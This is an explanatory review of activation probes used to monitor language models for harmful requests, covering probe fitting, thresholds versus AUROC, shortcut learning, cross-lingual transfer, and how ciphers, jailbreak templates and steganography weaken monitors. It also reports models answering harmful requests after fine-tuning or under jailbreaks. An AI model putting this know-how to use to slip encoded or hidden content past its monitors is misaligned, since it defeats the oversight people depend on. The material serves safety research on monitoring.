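# Whether safety-relevant features inside language models survive translation, ciphers and steganography

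## What a probe measures and what it means for a feature to survive encoding

Activation monitoring supervises a large language model by reading the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, instead of or as well as its input and output text. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes a reply piece by piece, each time using the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training doesn't always work, so they add monitors as a second defence. One kind of monitor is a separate program that reads the conversation. An activation monitor, also called a white-box monitor, is usually much smaller, a formula with a few thousand coefficients that turns the model's internal state into a score.

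Probing started as a diagnostic method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's Gemini models, traces it to work from 2016 on what information a simple classifier could recover from a frozen network's internal state. Researchers have since turned the same classifiers into safety tools, partly because they need almost no extra computation, since the model has to compute its internal state anyway. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) timed their monitor at 0.04 seconds on a test where the fastest separate guard model took 4.85 seconds.

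The other advantage of monitoring a model's internals is less certain. Developers mostly build these monitors from plain English examples, while users also write in Swahili, paste in cipher text, or ask for replies that no outsider can read. A monitor of the text has to handle each new form separately, but a monitor of the internals might not if the model represents "this is a request for a weapon" the same way in every form. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a hard one to answer because "the signal survives" can mean several things, some of which can be true in practice when others are false.

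### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used in many of these experiments, each vector has 3,584 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (28 in that model). Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately.

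Neither module overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it on. In the notation of *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), if $x_\ell(p,t)$ is the vector for token $t$ of prompt $p$ as it enters layer $\ell$, then

$$x_{\ell+1}(p,t) = x_\ell(p,t) + a_\ell(p,t) + m_\ell(p,t),$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention module's contribution and $m_\ell$ the MLP's. The running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, and activations are what a monitor reads. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

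Attention does not draw on later tokens, so an activation can reflect only its own token and those before it. The last token of a request is therefore the first whose activation can reflect the whole request. The choice of layer also matters. Verma and colleagues compared four layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four toxicity tests. With the same texts and training recipe, their classifier averaged 73.4% accuracy at layer 57 and 59.1% at the last layer.

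### Probes and directions

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation $h$ and returns a score for some property, such as whether the request is harmful. Most probes are linear: they multiply each entry of $h$ by a weight and add up the results. A logistic probe then squeezes the sum into a probability,

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

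To fit a probe, researchers run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled prompts, record the activations, and choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best reproduce the labels, without changing the model. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) fits a probe of this form at each layer on English prompts and applies it unchanged to prompts in other languages. This is the basic design of a transfer experiment.

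A simpler recipe skips the fitting. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, average the activations of a set of harmful prompts to get $\mu_H$, do the same for harmless prompts to get $\mu_N$, and take the arrow from one average to the other:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)^\top v.$$

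This is the difference-of-means method, and $v$ is the harmfulness direction. Dividing by the arrow's length makes $v$ one unit long, so the score $s(x)$ measures how far along the arrow a prompt lies. For example, if activations had two dimensions instead of thousands, and harmless prompts averaged $(0,0)$ and harmful ones $(3,4)$, the direction would be $(0.6, 0.8)$. The average harmful prompt would score 5. A prompt with activation $(2,1)$ would score $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, which is two-fifths of the way along the arrow.

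With both recipes, the direction captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts, including their wording. It is also only one convenient choice among many possible harmfulness directions. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports an experiment that repeatedly fitted a harm probe and subtracted the part of the activations that the probe had used before fitting the next one. The probes stayed almost as accurate as the first for about 100 rounds and better than chance for about 300.

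A direction also allows experiments on behaviour, because researchers can change the activations while the model runs. Aziz and colleagues write removal as

$$h \leftarrow h - v v^\top h,$$

which erases whatever part of $h$ lies along $v$, and addition as $h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength. The general name for this is steering. The best-known case is the refusal direction: remove it and the model stops refusing harmful requests, add it and the model refuses harmless ones.

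### From scores to alarms

A monitor turns a score into a decision by using a threshold, a value above which it raises an alarm. The threshold determines both the share of harmful examples the monitor catches and the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. Operators usually set the threshold on harmless traffic. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) set its threshold so that 98.5% of 500 ordinary chatbot answers fell below it, then kept it fixed for every later test.

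A monitor's false-alarm rate has to be low because harmful requests are rare. If, for illustration, one request in a thousand were harmful, a monitor that caught 95% of harmful requests and had a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones per 100,000 requests.

Research papers tend to report something else, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). It is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one:

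$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big).$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales. Adding the same constant to every score, or halving every score, doesn't change the AUROC, but either change can make a monitor with a fixed threshold unreliable.

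A second measure is the separation $d'$, the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If both sets of scores follow normal curves with the same spread, the two measures are linked by

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (Subtract a random harmless score from a random harmful one. The result is again normal, its mean is the gap between the averages, and its spread is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger; the AUROC is the chance that it comes out positive.) Near the top, this curve is very flat. Large losses of separation cost the AUROC only a few hundredths.

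### Three ways to change the form of a text

Translation expresses the same meaning in another human language. "The capital of France is Paris" becomes "La capital de Francia es París", which a Spanish reader can understand without a key. How well a model handles the translated text depends largely on how much of that language was in its training data. Developers rarely publish that amount, so Aziz and colleagues use each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as a proxy. They call a language low-resource if its share is below 0.1%, a group that includes Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

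A cipher rewrites text by a rule that makes it unreadable without hiding that a message is there. ROT-13 moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. In an example that Fang and Marks (2025) gave their models in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, "Paris" becomes "Cnevf".

Steganography hides the presence of a message, whereas cryptography makes a message hard to recover (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025, *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*). For example, the acrostic "Pack a raincoat. Arrive before ten. Return the keys at noon. Ice cream is nearby. See you soon." reads as an ordinary travel note, but the first letters of its sentences spell PARIS.

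### Why the signal ought to survive, and where the argument is weak

The case for trusting an activation monitor across all of these forms is easy to state. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a methodology for rating how well AI systems resist attack, recommends such monitors because in many cases they are harder to bypass than text filters, being "coupled to the model's computation and understanding of the response it is producing". (It adds that they need calibration and validation.) Spelled out, the reasoning goes something like this:

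1. To give a useful answer, the model has to work out what the text means.
2. Whatever it works out must be present in the activations, since nothing else connects its input to its output.
3. So a monitor that reads the meaning there will work whatever the text looks like on the surface.

Some evidence supports this argument. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a training method that targets the internal representations that lead to harmful output, without trying to anticipate particular attacks. The method generalised well to attacks absent from its training. *Activation Monitoring* reports that simple probes were comparable in accuracy to strong text classifiers and more robust to deliberate attack. Fang and Marks could read English words out of a model's later middle layers while it was writing ROT-13.

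The first premise fails when the model can't decode the text. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor may miss harm in a language the underlying model doesn't understand. They also found that the model's internal representations of a sentence and its encoded version are far less similar than those of a sentence and its translation. A model that can't read a request at all can't answer it either, but one that partly understands a request in broken cipher may be able to answer it while its internal signal of harm stays weak. A model acting as an agent, with access to email or other software, can also forward a string it can't decode to someone who can.

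Even if a model's activations encode a prompt's meaning, they may not encode it along the direction a probe learned from English, or at the same strength. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages still tend to outscore harmless ones on a direction learned from high-resource languages, but that their scores shift downward. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts also shrinks in low-resource languages when the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones.

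Hidden messages pose a different problem, because the model may never represent their meaning. A model that writes the travel note above could handle PARIS as five constraints on how sentences begin, without activating anything that represents a city. The message may also come from outside the model. Norelli and Bronstein show that a model can carry information it is supposedly incapable of expressing. In such a case, the premise that a useful answer requires understanding doesn't apply to the hidden text, and a harm probe may respond only to the innocent cover text. A monitor might still find traces of the encoding work, which Revankar and colleagues built theirs to detect, but this would show that the model is hiding something without necessarily revealing what.

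### Four senses of "survives"

Researchers who report that a feature survives a change of form may have measured any of the following.

- Refitting: a new probe, trained on examples in the new form, can find the property.
- Ranking: the English probe, applied unchanged, still scores harmful examples above harmless ones.
- Threshold: the English probe still works with the English threshold, at acceptable rates of catches and false alarms.
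- Control: adding or removing the English direction still changes what the model does.

Refitting the probe is the easiest test for a feature to pass. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out that a refitted probe shows only that the information is present somewhere, so they tested whether the original readout still held by applying their probes unchanged. Frozen and refitted probes can give very different results. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, probes trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, but adding a single family of ciphers to the training data improved them dramatically. The property was still present, but not along the direction the plain-text probe used. Refitting also requires labelled examples, which a defender doesn't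 have for a code that two people have just invented.

If a probe still ranks encoded examples well, refitting it will normally succeed too, since the refit can always keep the old weights. But good ranking doesn't guarantee that the old threshold still works. This gap matters most in practice, because a deployed monitor acts on its threshold and a published AUROC doesn't test it.

Control differs from the other three because a probe can pick up a pattern that accompanies a behaviour without producing it. The title of *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) refers to this distinction: a layer can separate two conditions without error and still provide no way to control what the model does. Cao and colleagues note the same limit in their own results, which show what the model's states carry but not what the model uses. A steering experiment that works in Yoruba is evidence that the model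 uses the direction in Yoruba, but it is little evidence that an alarm based on that direction would go off at the right moment. Likewise, an alarm that goes off at the right moment is little evidence that the model uses the direction.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a probe's scores on English prompts are normally distributed, with mean 4 for harmful prompts, mean 0 for harmless ones, and standard deviation 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 flags 95% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones. On prompts in another language, the same probe's scores have mean 1.5 for harmful prompts and −1.5 for harmless ones, still with standard deviation 1.

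| | English, old threshold (2.33) | Other language, old threshold (2.33) | Other language, reset threshold (0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| False alarms | 1% | 0.006% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 95% | 20% | 75% |

The AUROC barely changes, but the monitor misses four in five harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold to restore the 1% false-alarm rate recovers much of the loss, though not all of it.

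The damage has two parts. The midpoint between the groups has dropped from 2 to 0, and the gap between them has narrowed from 4 to 3. If only the midpoint had moved (means of 2 and −2), the AUROC would have stayed at 0.998, the old threshold would have caught 37%, and a new threshold would have restored the catch rate to 95%. Anyone with some examples of the new language can repair a shift this way, but a new threshold can't repair the narrowing. With a gap of 2, the AUROC would still look respectable at 0.92, but the best possible catch rate at 1% false alarms would be 37%.

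Rotation also narrows the gap that a probe measures. If the true direction of harm turns by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe's, only a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the gap remains along the probe's direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measured turns of up to 35° between a model and its later versions, and the old probes kept a similar AUROC. This is unsurprising, because the cosine of 35° is 0.82, which would cut the invented gap from 4 to about 3.3 and the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.990 if the spread stayed the same. The catch rate at 1% false alarms would fall to 83%. The same paper found that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, so a threshold that fails on Swahili prompts may be failing because the prompts are different, not because of the language. A fair test therefore also needs a new set of English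 prompts.

Cao and colleagues found a similar real case, though they changed the model rather than the language. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, which produced 138 variants, and applied each original model's probe to its variants. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the variants. At the last token before the answer, the AUROC was at least 0.981 in all 138. But in those 84, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. The average gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to about half its original size, and the harmful scores had spread out.

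In that experiment, the scores for harmless requests stayed about the same, and none crossed the threshold in any variant. The hypothetical monitor also raises few false alarms in the new language, with the rate falling from one in 100 to about one in 16,000. An operator who tracked only false alarms would think the monitor was working very well.

### Reading the prompt and reading the output

A model has a separate activation for each token at each layer, although the discussion so far has treated "the activation" as if there were only one. The token position at which a monitor reads can change its result as much as the language of the text does.

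*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) describes the common probe design, which reads activations once, at the final token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Chat software appends a few fixed tokens to every request to mark the end of the user's turn, so the prompt ends a few tokens after the request does. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) reports that activations at the end of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the end of the prompt cluster by whether the model is going to refuse. The 39% miss rate in Cao and colleagues' experiment was measured at the end of the prompt. At the end of the request, the frozen probes missed at most 3% in the same variants, so whether the signal survived depended on which token was read, even with the same model and requests.

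In Doda's own experiment, probes that read the final prompt token caught about 95% of plain harmful requests in three models. They caught only 64% to 87% of the same requests when these were wrapped in jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play and other distractions. Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapper for 279 of the misses, and in all 279 the probe fired on the request's own tokens. Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. A statistical model of how the activations change from token to token caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts.

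Most studies of harm and language read activations from the prompt, either at its final token, as Aziz and colleagues do, or averaged over all its tokens, as Verma and colleagues do. These studies test text that a model takes in. Each token the model generates is also fed back into it and produces activations, which a monitor can read as the reply unfolds. If a user asks in plain English for an answer in ROT-13, a monitor on the prompt reads only activations from ordinary English. A monitor on the reply reads activations that have to support the next few letters of cipher text, whatever else they carry about the meaning. Good results on the prompt therefore don't establish that a monitor would work on the reply.

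Reading the output also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token of a harmless reply had an independent 1% chance of setting off the monitor, a reply of 200 tokens would do so 87% of the time. Real token scores aren't independent, but longer replies still tend to raise more false alarms, so an output monitor needs some rule for combining scores. Revankar and colleagues score every generated token and look for a burst of high scores across five tokens, ignoring isolated spikes.

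## What a harm probe picks up in plain English text

Researchers usually train a harm probe on harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from another. A common pairing is AdvBench (520 harmful instructions) with Alpaca (a large set of everyday instructions). Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. A rule based only on the final punctuation separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation before fitting any probes. Otherwise, a probe could score almost perfectly without detecting harm at all.

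This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a classifier gets the right labels from a feature that happens to accompany them in the training data. Shortcut learning also occurs in other kinds of probes. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe for malicious instructions shown on the screen of a computer-using agent, and reports that the presence of overlaid text alone could account for the probe's score.

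### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, measured how much harm probes depend on shortcuts. They trained probes on the last token of each prompt in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0.4% and 43% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which was not in their training data.

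The worst of these probes flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.4% of AdvBench's harmful instructions and 5.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a harmless collection. A likely explanation is that ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, contains questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench contain instructions, so a probe could learn that questions are harmful and instructions are safe. In all seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught fewer AdvBench prompts than the one trained on BeaverTailsEval.

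To test for this kind of shortcut, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the innocent versions, which changed their phrasing but not their meaning. A probe that responded to harm would flag neither version. These are the results for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca:

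| Model | Innocent version flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The second shortcut is individual trigger words. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain words such as "kill" in innocent contexts. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original collections. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words into a meaning, were 94% to 98% accurate.

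In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the probes could fit the training labels using either meaning or phrasing, so the training data did not favor meaning. The experiments support this narrower claim, not the paper's conclusion that superficial pattern-learning is inherent to probing. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of each collection correctly, so they can make the distinction.

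But models may not fully make this distinction unless a prompt calls for it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested probes on collections they weren't trained on, with and without a classification question at the end of each prompt. In a Llama model, a question about intent raised the AUROC on HarmBench, another harmful collection, from 0.81 to 0.91. In a Qwen model, the questions made little difference.

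### Hard negatives

The standard remedy for shortcuts is to use hard negatives, which are harmless examples that share as many surface features as possible with the harmful ones. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe counterparts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?"

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. Each test held out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, so a probe couldn't rely on vocabulary specific to that type. Probes on four base models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. This is good evidence that a probe can get information from activations that word or letter counts don't provide.

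The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful. They flagged no more than 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so measuring false alarms only on Alpaca would have missed this problem.

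In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) matched the examples even more closely, pairing each disguised harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in a similar form. To check that the two requests in each pair differed, Schwarz had three models answer them. The models gave harmful help on 26% to 61% of the harmful requests and on at most 1.4% of the harmless ones.

A difference-of-means direction fitted on unrelated collections of harmful and harmless prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on held-out prompts from those collections. On 163 matched pairs, its AUROC fell to between 0.590 and 0.690, and at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 7% to 15% of the harmful requests. In a revised version of the paper, which uses 70 newly generated pairs that Schwarz reviewed by hand, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.701 and 0.860. Thresholds carried over from the unrelated collections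 still flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless prompts in these pairs.

The direction did contain some information about harm. In the three models, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin in 66%, 72% and 85% of the 163 pairs. But scores varied a lot from pair to pair. A harmless question about poisons, say, might score higher than a harmful request about tax, and then no single threshold would classify both correctly. Word-count classifiers did worse than the probes on the revised pairs, with AUROCs of 0.535 to 0.567, although they had also done well on the unrelated collections.

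Training on matched pairs helps. In the revised study, one classifier trained this way reached 0.95 to 0.97 in three models, so the distinction was present in the activations and the original direction had missed most of it. However, text classifiers trained on the pairs also ranked them well, which means some surface cues remained. In the first version, Schwarz found that classifiers trained on pairs flagged 80% to 100% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so they had probably learned different shortcuts.

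*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Adding an attack-free version of each formatted attack to the training data cut false alarms on such versions from 59% to 17% in one test setting and from 39% to 6% in another. In the second setting, the detection rate for plain attacks also fell from 89% to 58%.

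### High AUROC, few catches

Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in 12 small models from four families, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples for each. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The simpler difference-of-means method had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6%.

ShieldGemma, a separate guard model with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same test but caught only 30.4%. With that AUROC, it would have caught about 45% if its scores had followed two normal curves with equal spread. The shortfall suggests that some harmless prompts scored unusually high and raised the threshold, and the problem was indeed worst against XSTest. Two other guard models, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, caught 99.6% and 93.2%, so high catch rates were possible on this test. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust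 Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) emphasises results at low false-alarm rates because they are the most relevant to deployment.

Llorente-Saguer's rankings also held up on new collections, which seems to conflict with the collapse in accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported in *False Sense of Security*. Directions fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca separated HarmBench's harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.979. Part of the difference may come from measuring AUROC instead of accuracy. The removal of punctuation and the choice of layer and tokens may also matter. However, HarmBench and XSTest are separate collections with their own styles, so their prompts are easier to tell apart than matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

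### Harmfulness and refusal

A harm probe can also pick up whether the model is about to refuse a request. Chat models refuse most openly harmful requests in English, so in ordinary training data the harmful requests and the refused requests are nearly the same set. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at the end of the request and at the end of the prompt. They chose these positions because models refuse harmful requests much less often without the fixed tokens that chat software adds between the two, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

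They computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either one to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't show that the directions did different things.

Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing would produce opposite answers. After a request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The model normally answers "Certainly" for a request to make a bomb, and subtracting the harmfulness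 direction changed this answer to "No".

The best explanation is that the harmfulness direction changes how the model classifies the request, and that the wording of the reply follows from this. The direction produces refusals without the added question and "Certainly" with it, so it can't simply make either refusal or agreement more likely.

The refusal direction is harder to interpret. A reader of the researchers' post about the work objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model output words associated with refusal. This makes the name "refusal direction" less apt, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal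 directions do, so a probe trained on one kind of harm may be less reliable on others.

Llorente-Saguer found further evidence of the separation. In four chat models, a direction fitted on activations pooled across the request was about 73° from one fitted at the end of the prompt. Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights barely affected the pooled probes, whose AUROCs stayed within 0.003 of those for the original model. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and proposes training that couples the two directions.

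For a monitor, the harmfulness signal is usually more useful than the refusal signal, because the requests that matter most are those the model is going to answer. A probe that had learned refusal would tend to miss successful jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments. On Qwen2 it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. However, *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) warns against treating accurate detection of harmful inputs as proof that a model behaves safely.

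### From a base model to its successors

Developers usually train a base model on a large body of text, then make other models from it, such as chat models and reasoning models. An auditor can reuse one probe on all of these models if the direction that represents harm stays the same. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied each of its four base-model probes to a chat model and to a distilled model, which learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the harm direction had rotated by 17° to 35°.

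In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from rotation alone. This may be because some of the rotation was in dimensions the probes don't use. The rotation had little to do with safety in particular, since directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by comparable amounts.

The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model is a clear exception. Llorente-Saguer found that its harm direction turned by 73° between the base and chat versions. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, but it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a direction fitted on the chat model itself caught 75.1%. The AUROC was therefore a poor guide to how many harmful prompts a reused probe would miss.

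Transfer between models is also an easier test than transfer between languages. A successor model is tested on the same English prompts as its base model, so a probe can keep relying on the same shortcuts as well as on any real signal of harm. On the distilled models, the transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming-sounding prompts as harmful.

### When the surface changes

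In a small experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Schwarz inserted spaces or underscores into matched pairs of requests, which changed how the text looked but left it readable to the model. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and 0.721 with underscores. The model's ability to distinguish the requests barely changed. When shown both requests in a pair, it chose correctly in both orders for 144 of 151 pairs with the original text, 146 with spaces and 144 with underscores. Part of the probe's decline may be an artefact, because the probe read only 64 tokens and the altered requests were longer than that.

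A linear probe is vulnerable to this because it adds up everything its direction captures. Suppose, as a simplification, that the difference between harmful and harmless activations has one part due to wording and another due to meaning. The gap between average scores is then

$$w^\top \Delta h = w^\top \Delta h_{\text{wording}} + w^\top \Delta h_{\text{meaning}}.$$

Suppose an English probe's average scores for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 4 standard deviations, with wording contributing 2.5 and meaning 1.5. If an encoding removes the contribution from wording but preserves the one from meaning, the AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.86. If harmless scores stay centred on zero, a threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts in English now catches 20%. The model's representation of meaning is unchanged in this example, so a probe's failure to transfer is weak evidence that a model no longer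 represents harm.

A successful transfer can also mislead, because many shortcuts survive a change of form. ROT-13 preserves word lengths and the final full stop, and translation usually preserves the topic and whether a prompt is a question or an instruction. A probe that still separates AdvBench from Alpaca after both are translated into Swahili may be using the same shortcuts as before. A more informative test would use translated twins and compare the probe with a text-only classifier trained on the same Swahili prompts, especially since separation from hard negatives already shrinks in low-resource languages.

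## How models share meaning across languages

A probe trained on English can detect harm from the meaning of a Swahili prompt only if the model represents that meaning in much the same way in both languages. Research since 2024 suggests that models often do this in their middle layers. On the usual account, early layers process the script and join word fragments, middle layers work on meaning in a form that many languages share, and late layers choose words in the output language. Most of the evidence comes from single words and ordinary sentences in widely used languages, so it is weaker evidence about harmful requests in rare languages.

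### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

Much of this account rests on the logit lens, a technique that a blogger known as nostalgebraist published in 2020. A model normally predicts its next token by multiplying the last layer's activation by a matrix $U$, which has one row $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

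$$p_\ell(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h_\ell}}{\sum_{t'} e^{u_{t'} \cdot h_\ell}}.$$

The calculation works at any layer because all layers add to the same residual stream, so their activations have the same number of entries. It shows roughly which token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Fang and Marks applied this technique to reasoning in ROT-13.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The researchers wrote prompts with one obvious next word. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" (flower) for the model to translate. Others had the model repeat a word or fill in a missing one. Each Chinese word was a single token with a single-token English equivalent, so the researchers could compare the probabilities of "花"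 and "flower" at every layer.

The largest model has 80 layers. In the first 40, neither word had a noticeable probability, and the lens's output was close to uniform over the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable, even though neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English words happen to lie nearest to them. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English and back, because the lens shows only the part of an activation that bears on choosing the next token. They measured how closely activations aligned with the directions of output tokens, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The activations stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. The rest could hold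 context, or meaning in a more abstract form. A probe can use the parts of an activation that the lens misses, so a layer where the lens shows only noise may still be a good place for a probe.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested the idea on natural sentences. They paired 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and measured the cosine similarity between each pair's activations at each layer. Since unrelated sentences can also have similar activations, they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs. Translations were more similar than mismatched pairs, most clearly in the middle layers.

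They also ran the lens on 1,000 passages of Chinese text in Llama 3. Between layers 17 and 31, activations were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan 2, a mainly Chinese model, the pattern reversed, and middle-layer activations for English text were closer to Chinese. BLOOM, which had a more balanced mix of training languages, showed no clear preference, and its middle layers mostly decoded to meaningless symbols. Translations still had similar activations in BLOOM, so models can share representations across languages without going through English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports that shared representations form without English or any other dominant language.

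Similar activations could still be a by-product that the model doesn't use. To check, Wu and colleagues computed a steering vector from the words "Good" and "Bad" and added it to Llama 3's activations while the model was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. This English vector changed the sentiment of the text about as well as vectors computed from Spanish or Chinese words did.

### Swapping activations between prompts

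Activation patching is a more precise way to find out what a model uses. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this with pairs of translation prompts in the 32-layer version of Llama 2. For example, one prompt might ask the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

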